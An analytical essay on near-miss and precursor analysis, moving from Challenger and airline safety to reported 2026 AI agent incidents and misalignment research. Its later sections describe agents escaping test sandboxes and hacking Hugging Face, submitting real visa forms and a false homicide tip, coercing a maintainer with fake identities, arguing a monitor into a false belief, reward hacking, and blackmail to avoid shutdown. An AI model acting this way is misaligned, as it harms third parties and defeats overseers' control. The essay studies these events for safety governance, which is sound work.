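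People's response to a near-miss also depends on how they see it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes the abstract of later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin. In that research, people who saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves.

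These choices were hypothetical, and nobody in the experiments had a career or a launch date at stake. The experiments show that one person can misread a lucky escape in a single sitting, without pressure from budgets or managers, but not how an organization shifts its standard over several years.

### Which near-misses airlines learned from

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, looked for the same tendency in American airline data from 1990 to 2007. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed*, airlines learned from a near-miss if it belonged to a recognized category that was already known to have caused accidents. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) gives fires on board and ice on the wings as examples. Airlines paid less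 attention to events that had not yet caused an accident, such as an aircraft rolling on a runway when it should have been standing still.

So airlines learned best about dangers that had already caused accidents, where a near-miss adds the least new information. Part of the improvement may also come from regulators rather than from near-misses. After an accident, regulators often require airlines to fix its cause, which could reduce similar accidents whether or not anyone studied the near-misses.

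Madsen and colleagues give the crash of Southwest Flight 1455 as an example of normalized deviance. In March 2000 the pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California, a kind of approach that had worked before. The aircraft ran off the end, went through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station.

Near misses also show how hard it can be to tell skill from luck. In one month, equipment at four American airports recorded aircraft that came within three seconds of a possible collision on the ground, but none collided on the taxiways.

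| Airport | Near-collisions | Aircraft interactions | Near-collisions per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

The researchers ask whether Atlanta is more likely to have a collision or is better at moving aircraft close together. Claims Journal puts near-collisions at Atlanta 31 per cent above those at Minneapolis, but by these figures Atlanta's rate per interaction was about 11 per cent lower. Memphis had by far the highest rate, though five events in a month are too few to conclude much. The counts alone can't settle the researchers' question, because they don't show whether the controllers had planned such close spacing or had lost track of the aircraft.

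### Rule-breaking, complacency and sensible revision

Vaughan used "normalization of deviance" more narrowly than people often do now, when they apply it to any bad habit. She found that a launch constraint at NASA required an extra review, and that a waiver was the signed document recording an exception after that review. The manager who waived the constraint had therefore followed the procedure, although the Rogers Commission thought he had ignored the constraint.

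Stricter discipline would have done little at NASA, where people were already following rules that let them accept the damage. It might have helped at Texas City, where the supervisor who signed off on a faulty control valve came closer to breaking the rules. But the refinery's long tolerance of flammable clouds from its blowdown drum is closer to what Vaughan describes.

Complacency doesn't fit NASA well either, because booster engineers examined the rings and wrote up the damage for review. NASA was also willing to delay launches, having postponed Challenger's last launch three times and the previous shuttle's seven times. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had once caused a two-month delay. The Southwest approach looks more like a risky shortcut that had become routine, since nobody seems to have analysed it before the crash.

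Normalization of deviance is hard to distinguish from the sensible revision of a limit that was too strict. In a hypothetical example, a supplier says that its pumps should not vibrate at more than five millimetres a second. One plant raises the limit to seven after its engineers test several pumps to failure and find that none fails below 20. Another raises it to seven because its pump has run at that level for a year without failing. Both plants have analysed the problem, signed the forms and adopted the same limit. But only the engineers at the first plant know roughly how much vibration the pumps can withstand.

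NASA's case fell somewhere between the two. Its engineers were not relying only on past flights, because they also had the laboratory test in which a ring sealed with 0.095 inches missing. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that they knew what was happening to the rings without ever understanding why. A test of a ring with a piece cut out could not show how a cold ring would behave in a joint that was bending apart.

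### Whether anyone could have known beforehand

After a disaster, it is easy to pick out the warnings that mattered. Vaughan found the words "acceptable risk" in the paperwork for every kind of shuttle component, because NASA required engineers to assess whatever danger remained after they had done all they could to reduce it. More than 700 parts were in the same category as the boosters, which meant their failure could be catastrophic. If NASA had grounded the shuttle whenever one of these parts behaved unexpectedly, it might never have flown.

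The burden of false alarms is a serious objection to treating every anomaly as a warning. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, gives an example from the Ebola scare, when airline crews removed passengers who had flu-like symptoms and some connection to Africa. All of those tested by then were negative, so most experts called the incidents false alarms. Sandman points out that this judgement would change if one infected traveller passed the virus to other passengers.

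But some signs of trouble with the rings were visible without hindsight. In December 1982 NASA officially stopped counting the second ring as a full backup. Yet when gas reached a second ring in January 1985, engineers were reassured because that ring was undamaged, and they treated it as a backup again. Anyone who compared the two judgements in 1985 could have seen that they conflicted.

The April 1985 damage also exceeded the engineers' prediction that no burn could be deeper than 0.090 inches. The burn in the first ring near the nozzle was 0.171 inches deep. Their explanation may have been correct, but it came after the event. Also in 1985, they recognized that they needed data on how cold affected the rings, but a year later they still had none.

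This suggests a test for people to apply before they accept an anomaly. They write down why it is safe and what result would prove them wrong. If that result occurs, they stop until they understand it, even if they have a new explanation ready. They also compare each new anomaly with both the last exception and the original standard, to see how far they have moved from that standard.

The booster seals would have failed this test by mid-1985, but nobody seems to have worked out how many of the other 700 parts would have failed it too. The test could have singled out the seals before the accident if only three or four other parts would have failed, but it would have been nearly useless for deciding what to fix first if 200 would have.

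Vaughan did make one forecast without hindsight. She ended her 1996 book by warning that budget cuts and schedule pressure had returned to NASA and that history was repeating itself. Columbia broke up seven years later, but she didn't specify a date or a component, and NASA flew the shuttle about 40 times in between. Even if nothing at NASA had got worse, a steady 1 in 100 chance of disaster on each flight would have meant about a one in three chance of losing a shuttle in that time.

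### Vaughan's critics

Vaughan mainly disputes the official account. The Rogers Commission concluded that the people who decided to launch did not know the O-rings' recent history or that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and that they probably would not have launched if they had known everything. Vaughan replies that everyone knew about the recurring damage but disagreed about how dangerous it was. Both may be partly right, since a manager can know that rings have burned without having seen the arguments that the two-page summary left out.

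She also thinks the commission chose its witnesses badly. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. This made the discussion look more like a contest between good engineers and reckless managers than it was.

Vaughan's defence of NASA goes too far in places. She complains that the commission misquoted a 1977 memo by the Marshall engineer Leon Ray as calling the joint's design unacceptable, when he had written that making no change to the joint was unacceptable. But the commission's chapter on the history of the joint quotes Ray's phrase correctly, and it also quotes a 1979 memo in which Ray rejected Thiokol's position outright. Ray later helped to improve the joint, as Vaughan says, but his early objections were stronger than her account of the 1977 memo suggests.

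Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe flight encouraged the next. Vaughan and the Columbia board both answer that this is hindsight, since someone who plays Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, while NASA's engineers believed their analysis. That is a good reply to a charge of recklessness, but not to Feynman's more important criticism, that their belief was unreasonable. When a ring burned a third of the way to the point of failure, NASA claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design had called for no burning at all, so the burn showed that something was wrong and could not measure a margin of safety.

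Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, read Vaughan's draft and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." She reports that he felt her explanation had taken away his capacity to act. His complaint is fair, because the engineers who opposed the launch worked in the same culture and under the same pressures as those who didn't, so culture and pressure can't fully explain why only some of them opposed it. The Columbia board, which adopted much of Vaughan's account, added that individuals are still responsible for their actions.

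Before 1996, the leading explanation for the Challenger launch decision was groupthink, the tendency of a close group to put harmony ahead of criticism. Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster* mentions signs of it that social scientists found, including overconfidence and treating the contractor's engineers as outsiders. Groupthink may describe part of the teleconference, but it doesn't easily explain why NASA made similar decisions over several years while its staff changed.

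Another problem is how widely Vaughan applies her idea. She suggests that it also helps explain failing relationships, social workers who overlook abuse in foster families, and changes in what people tolerate in the media, and she calls the gradual acceptance of anomalies part of all change. If she is right, finding normalization of deviance in an organization is not much of a warning, because safe organizations will show it too.

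Forty years after the Challenger accident, Vaughan still holds that it was a mistake, not misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the commission misunderstood NASA's language. She also describes a lunch at NASA after the second shuttle accident, where she feared a hostile reception but people thanked her. One woman said in tears, "I can't believe we did this again." Their reaction shows that people inside NASA recognized the pattern, though both times they did so after the accident.

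### What a safe return is evidence of

When a shuttle came back with a burned O-ring, its return was some evidence that the joint could tolerate damage, but the burn was evidence that the joint did not work as designed. How much each should count depends on how often it would happen with a good joint and with a bad one.

Suppose an engineer thinks a joint is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If it is sound, gas burns a ring on one flight in 100, and one in 100 of those burns leads to disaster. If it is flawed, gas burns a ring on 30 flights in 100, and one in ten of those burns leads to disaster. Now suppose the shuttle returns safely with a burned ring.

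| What the engineer takes into account | Chance of this if the joint is sound | Chance of this if the joint is flawed | Resulting probability that the joint is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle returned | 99.99% | 97% | 49% |
| The shuttle returned with a burned ring | 0.99% | 27% | 96% |

An engineer who counts only the safe return becomes very slightly more confident in the joint, while one who also counts the burn becomes almost certain that it is flawed. The numbers are invented, but the difference will be large whenever burns are much more common in flawed joints than in sound ones and disasters are rare in both.

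More safe returns would not have helped NASA much in judging the risk. Before Challenger, seven shuttle flights returned safely with damage between the booster segments. By the calculation behind the rule of three, seven safe returns out of seven are compatible with a risk of disaster as high as 35 per cent on each flight with such damage.

NASA nevertheless used the safe returns to justify further flights, much as Dillon and Tinsley's participants credited the lucky manager with a success. Organizations tend to focus on the safe return and discount the damage because they were hoping for a safe return, and because repairing a barrier costs money and takes time. To give the damage proper weight, NASA would have had to record each burned ring as a failed barrier even when the flight succeeded, and judge the next burn against the original design, in which no gas reached the rings.

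## AI incidents and near-misses as precursor data

In October 2026 three American agencies published definitions under which an AI failure counts even if it causes no harm. A company that follows the new guidance would record a breached limit whatever the outcome. NASA, by contrast, treated each safe shuttle landing as evidence that burned O-rings were acceptable.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, the federal agencies responsible for technical standards, electronic intelligence and infrastructure security. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's name for AI.) The guidance concerns AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions such as browsing the web or running code. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator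 set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition generally excludes an agent that obeys instructions a hacker has hidden in a web page. A control near-miss stops short of a control incident but presents a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

Neither definition requires harm. At a refinery, a gas leak that drifts away without hurting anyone is a near-miss. By contrast, an agent that escapes from an isolated test counts as a control incident even if it damages nothing, and a failed escape attempt counts as a near-miss. The agencies are therefore asking companies to count failed barriers, which is closer to precursor analysis than to Heinrich's pyramid. But a control incident isn't automatically a precursor, because an agent can breach a limit unrelated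 to any path to a major accident.

### Five failures compared

A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a battle breaches no limit its operator set. The main barrier against harm is a reader who checks the answer. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites studies in which people often accepted incorrect AI recommendations, so this barrier is weak, and many such errors probably go undetected.

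The other four failures happened in 2026, during tests of AI agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had told one agent to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the practice copy failed to load, so the agent found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. The agent filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them.

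Another Claude model was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website as if it might know something about an unsolved murder (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). The tip went into the site's spam. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay that the police called "unacceptable" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this group of cases as "minimal".

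The most damaging case was at OpenAI. In July, agents being tested for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert.

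Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access and asked them to break into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, aimed at real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the company's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs.

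| Event | Limit breached | Harm | Barriers that remained | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's factual error | None | Usually none | A reader who checks | Often never detected |
| Visa applications | Use only the practice form | None known | The department's own processing | Up to about five months for the first |
| False homicide tip | Don't submit sensitive forms on real sites (implicit) | None known to the murder inquiry | Spam filter, then police vetting | 72 days |
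| OpenAI's test | Stay off the internet and away from other agents | Break-in at another company, some private data taken | Few, mainly detection by people | 8 days from the break-in to OpenAI's alert |
| AISI's test | Attack only the simulated network (implicit) | No real-world harm found | A human code reviewer | Up to 3 days, then about an hour to stop |

Ranked by harm, the AISI test would sit with the visa applications, but a precursor analyst would separate them because of what each could have led to. The most familiar way an AI agent could cause a major accident is by breaking into computers that a hospital or a chemical plant depends on. OpenAI's agents had already completed many of the steps this would take. They had escaped their isolated environment and taken over parts of another company's systems, and they attacked an AI platform because they expected to find the answers there.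 In the AISI test, malicious code in shared software could have reached everyone who installed it if a reviewer had accepted the code. AISI judges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance". If one reviewer in 20 would have accepted the code, ten such attempts would have about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The false tip is more like the dropped hammer. It might have led detectives to suspect an innocent person, which would be serious for that person but wouldn't be a major accident.

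The visa applications are harder to classify. An incomplete visa application doesn't kill anyone, but the same failure could be dangerous elsewhere. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to rehearse valve changes on a refinery simulator. The simulator fails to load, and the agent, which also has access to the live controls, makes the changes on those instead. The visa case would be a useful warning for refineries if they gave agents that kind of access, much as a train passing a red signal on a safe stretch of track is a warning about the dangerous stretches. Where agents can only fill in forms, the same failure would do little more than waste paperwork.

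### Estimating what the remaining barriers were worth

Nuclear precursor scores depend on long records of equipment failures. Nobody has comparable records of how often a software maintainer accepts malicious code from an AI agent, so a score for the AISI test would be mostly guesswork.

Developers have begun to measure some barriers, though usually after an incident. After its evaluation went wrong, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure in that evaluation. It found that the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT could cut the rate of attacks more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had left out those protections in July to see the model's full ability, and AISI had switched off safety filters for the same reason. A nuclear analyst would treat this like a generator that is out for maintenance, which adds risk only while it is out. But developers want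 to know the full ability of every new model, so they keep removing the protections.

Anthropic also checked its barriers after discovering four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it open. The filters on a publicly available Claude model would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the worst one, because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated argument that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. If one bad argument can defeat both the model's training and the monitor, the two barriers do not fail independently, just as the gauge and the switch did not at Buncefield.

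In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend against treating the test setting as a reason to discount these events, even where a model's reasoning describes the people it targets as simulated. In their replications, Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Their advice seems right for deciding what to investigate, but it doesn't make the rate of such events in a test a good estimate of the rate in ordinary use, where a model has different tasks and more safeguards.

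### Tasks that could not be finished

Several of the failures began with a task that the model could not complete as given. The practice visa form did not load. In OpenAI's test, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the break-in. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made it appear that no solution existed within the rules. Anthropic calls this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. Anderson reports that the company puts most of the cases in its October report under this heading.

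This gives some support to the common-cause claim, because impossible tasks preceded both a harmless visa application and a serious break-in. Developers can act on this by finding and removing impossible tasks, or by rewarding models for reporting that a task is broken, as OpenAI says it now does more widely.

The evidence is incomplete, though, because a proper test would also count the impossible tasks on which agents gave up. AISI saw agents go out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. The false homicide tip doesn't fit either, since nothing seems to have blocked that model's task.

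### Early signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents had breached the same limits for weeks before they reached Hugging Face. The dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

On 8 May, during training, an agent that could not finish its task tried to reach the internet and failed. By the federal definition, this was probably a control near-miss. Within a week agents were leaving one another messages, which they were not supposed to be able to do, and on 26 May some agents reached the internet. A team inside the company noticed some of this at about that time. On 27 June a security alert led responders to agents that were probing the internal network, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff found that agents had taken control of the service. The staff repaired it and blocked the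 routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again by a new route.

These events resemble the flammable clouds at Texas City more than the minor injuries there. Each was a failure of the same barrier that later failed with much worse consequences. The repairs fixed the particular faults, but nobody in charge realized that the agents were working together. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals should have prompted an earlier response. It estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it improved that monitoring with hindsight, so the monitoring may give less warning of a different kind of incident.

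As at Texas City, hindsight may make the warnings look clearer than they were. To judge the 27 June advice fairly, one would want to know how many similar alerts the same staff had correctly dismissed in the months before.

In Anthropic's case, it isn't clear whether anybody saw a warning. In a follow-up letter, U.S. Rep. Casar's office asks for the second time whether anyone noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July. If nobody did, the company had a monitoring problem, but if somebody did and the tests continued, the problem would be closer to NASA's.

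### Why the databases cannot support a pyramid

Two public collections of AI failures are large enough that someone might try to build an accident pyramid from them. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and covers alleged harms and near-harms. The OECD's incidents monitor scans the news. It counts an event as an incident only if harm has occurred, and can label an event that could plausibly lead to harm a hazard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares these definitions with several others and finds no agreement on whether unrealized harm should count.

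Both collections depend heavily on what journalists choose to report, which affects the ratio of minor harms to disasters. Suppose that in one year AI systems make ten million harmless errors, cause 1,000 minor harms and cause one disaster. If the press reports one in 100,000 of the harmless errors, one in 100 of the minor harms and the disaster, a database will contain 100 harmless errors, ten minor harms and one disaster. Editors' choices give this pyramid its tidy shape. If they lost interest in minor harms and reported half as many, the ratio of minor harms to disasters in the database would halve, even though the AI systems had not changed.

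News coverage also brings in events that are not AI failures. OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) is an entry about a government order. According to the monitor, no harm had occurred, but the order was based on security concerns and so was more than background information. That is a reasonable way to file a news story, but including such entries inflates a count of AI failures, just as including inspections would inflate a count of factory accidents.

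Neither database measures exposure, the equivalent of hours worked at a mine, so incidents could double just because people used AI agents twice as much. Anthropic is a rare example of a company that published a denominator, the number of transcripts it searched for incidents, but even that is hard to use. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a hacking test, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. This search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, turned up in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, so the rate was four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, mainly because Claude did not have the same opportunity to cause such an incident in most of the larger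 set.

Models also change faster than anyone can collect data on them, whereas Yorio and Moore could follow mines for 13 years. When Anthropic simulated the worst of its four incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far such simulations apply to the real world, but if the difference is even roughly right, a ratio based on Mythos 5 would have been out of date within months.

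Researchers haven't settled how to count repeats, either. The visa applications could be one incident or 20, and AISI says that its 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours rather than being separate incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that when anyone can download a model, its developer usually can't see what it does afterwards. Company reports may therefore miss those models' failures altogether.

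A collection of cases is still useful for finding out what kinds of failure occur, which Hale's approach of separating accident scenarios requires. But it can't show how many small failures to expect for each large one.

### What developers have to report

Mandatory reporting would make incident data less dependent on the press, but existing American laws mostly require reports of severe harm, as Sidhu and colleagues' comparison shows.

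| | What developers report | Events without harm | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls | Only the deception, and only if it materially raises catastrophic risk outside a test designed to elicit it | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
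| New York (RAISE Act) | The same, in the final version of the law | The same | 72 hours |
| Federal guidance | Control incidents and near-misses | Yes | Voluntary |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the New York deadline, which applies from January 2027. An earlier version of the law tied reporting to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries.

California's definition may not cover any of the four agent failures. Nobody died or was injured. The deception clause concerns a model deceiving its own developer, whereas the false tip misled the police and the AISI agent tried to mislead a software maintainer. The OpenAI break-in comes closest, because the agents bypassed the company's own controls, but lawyers could argue over whether they used deception. A regulator who relied on that definition might therefore have received no report of the year's best precursors.

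GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, recommends extending the rules to near-misses and encouraging early, candid reports. Hoefer, who describes the proposal, adds that near-misses can reveal which controls fail repeatedly and which ones catch the failure. Such reports might have helped in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI had reported the May breaches to people outside the company, someone might have asked why testing was continuing, and other developers could have checked their own systems.

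Legal liability can discourage companies from reporting incidents. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Matias and Zhang think New York's law already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Railways have dealt with a similar problem through confidential reports, like those in Wright's study. A law could keep near-miss reports out of court while leaving the underlying computer logs available to anyone who was harmed. Companies would then have less to fear from reporting candidly, although some would surely try to describe real incidents as near-misses to get the protection.

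Deadlines that start at discovery can also create a bad incentive, because they put no pressure on a company to look for incidents. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false homicide tip and another nine to tell the police, yet it would have met a 15-day deadline that started at discovery.

A rule on near-misses would also need a threshold, because nobody could read millions of transcripts the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff can read every report from American plants. The first stage of Anthropic's large search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and the search ended with the same four incidents.

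### Is the industry normalizing deviance?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who thinks that AI companies are repeating the pattern Vaughan found at NASA. He argues that companies let AI models take consequential actions even though the models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker can slip text into what they read. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so in his view companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security, and they become less careful or drop human oversight "because it worked last time".

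The reasoning is sound, since a year without a successful attack may only mean that nobody has tried very hard. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a similar process among users, who rely on a system more after each satisfactory result, whether or not that reliance is warranted. But theirs is a perspective paper, and its graph of the process is illustrative and not based on measurements. Matias and Zhang mention that about half of the agent tools people had downloaded by early 2026 were designed for unconstrained environments. That shows broad permissions at one moment, but evidence of normalization would have to show companies loosening a standard they had once kept.

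AISI describes something similar in its account of its own incident. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Unlike NASA, which accepted more and more damage to the same joint, AISI kept its practice the same while the models it was testing became more capable. A limit can become unsafe in this way without anyone relaxing it, and comparing current practice with the original standard would not reveal the problem.

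OpenAI's behaviour after July is the best evidence against Rehberger. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second pause in the training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Also in September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of its standards in tests of whether the model acts as intended. Anthropic switched off internet access in all internal testing after the visa applications and the false tip, which had done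 almost no damage.

The first pause is weaker evidence than the others that OpenAI heeds warnings, because it followed a public break-in at another company, and NASA also stopped flying after Challenger. Departures from safe practice become normal when they seem to do no harm, so the response to smaller breaches is a better test. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue while agents probed the internal network. In September, the company halted its most advanced work for 11 days, at considerable cost, after one model gained limited internet access. By autumn, then, OpenAI was treating at least some near-misses as warnings. It is unclear whether that will last through a long quiet period, and NASA's record after Challenger is not encouraging.

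These reactions also come from the companies that build the models, whereas much of Rehberger's complaint is about businesses that connect agents to their email, files and payments. Pausing a training run doesn't affect how carefully an insurer or a hospital supervises the agents it already uses. Someone could test his claim in such businesses by tracking what share of an agent's actions needs human approval and how that share changes after months without trouble. A fall alone wouldn't prove him right, because the agents may have become more reliable. It would support his claim if the business had removed approvals only because nothing had gone wrong, rather than after testing the agents, as the plant did when it ran its pumps to failure before raising the vibration limit.

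## What everyday AI misbehaviour says about catastrophic misalignment

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from what people intended. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes this from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Misalignment is catastrophic when it causes a catastrophe or contributes substantially to one. This definition is close to how *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) words the risk it assesses.

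A catastrophe in this sense is far larger than a major accident. Grey and Segerie reserve the word for harm that affects about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people, but from which humanity could still recover. They call harm existential if humanity could never recover from it. The Texas City explosion killed 15 people, so anyone who infers the risk of an AI catastrophe from everyday failures is extrapolating much further than Heinrich did from bruises to disabling injuries.

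Everyday misbehaviour includes a chatbot that flatters a user or invents a reference, and a coding agent that gets a broken program through its tests by rewriting the tests. Developers can see such failures and train models to produce fewer of them. Someone who finds this reassuring about catastrophes is relying on an argument like this:

1. Everyday misbehaviour and catastrophic misalignment have the same causes.
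2. Training that reduces everyday misbehaviour removes those causes.
3. Therefore, a model that misbehaves less often is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

The argument also assumes that people can measure how often a model misbehaves. If training only teaches a model to behave well in tests, the measured rate will fall while the causes remain.

### Do small and catastrophic failures share causes?

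The best evidence for shared causes is emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular task, and developers expect it to change little else. But Betley and colleagues found that a model they had fine-tuned only to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity. Other researchers have since produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on incorrect advice, and even on data that looks harmless.

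MacDiarmid and colleagues looked for the same effect in a more realistic setting in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, as the agent that rewrites its tests does. The researchers told a model about these tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to attempt sabotage, cooperate with malicious users and fake agreement with its developers' aims. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

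This supports the first premise, because the same training produced both a common fault and some much more serious behaviour. However, the researchers had supplied the tricks, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen without help. Another result counts against using the rate of cheating as a warning. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to the wider misbehaviour. Two models can therefore cheat equally often while only one is inclined to sabotage.

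In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared how fine-tuning changed models' internal activity on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, and found moderate to high overlap between the two. This suggests that the narrow and the broad misbehaviour partly share a mechanism, though overlap alone doesn't prove that the shared part causes either.

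Real incidents also give the first premise some support. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's unauthorized access to outside systems to a failure of operational security and to two tendencies in the company's models: motivated reasoning, and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. We would expect this if small failures foreshadow larger ones. But "motivated reasoning" is almost as broad a cause as "poor management". It would also help to know how many other tendencies in the same system cards never led to an incident.

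All this evidence links small failures to somewhat larger ones, and none of it comes from a catastrophe. In the Domingues study, the behaviour closest to a catastrophe also changed least. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after. They scored each change as a fraction of the room left for it to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

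If a model deceives people in 10 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 28 per cent afterwards, the shift is 0.18/0.90, or 0.2. In the most susceptible model, Ministral-3-14B, the average shift was 0.64 for both dangerous content and deception, but only 0.18 for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the other seven models, the weapons shift was 0.08 or less. Perhaps developers train models hardest to refuse requests for help with these weapons. Either way, a cause that affects many kinds of misbehaviour may have little effect on the most dangerous kind.

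Everyday failures also differ in their causes. In tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that training mostly hadn't rewarded this behaviour by accident. Almost all of the safety training had consisted of chat, so it did not cover situations in which the model acted as an agent. The researchers think the model drew instead on its earliest training data, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude, which is some evidence for this explanation. Eliminating all reward hacking would not have closed this gap in the safety training.

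### Does fixing small failures remove their causes?

Kutasov and colleagues then compared several ways of fixing the problem. They used three fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the bad option 22 per cent of the time. The table shows how often it did so after different kinds of extra training. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

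| Extra training | Millions of tokens | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 | 3% |
| More examples with better reasoning | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1% |

The last two methods worked equally well on these dilemmas. But in the researchers' separate audits, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour, training on advice improved the results while training on similar temptations did not. The researchers warn that training on similar temptations is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

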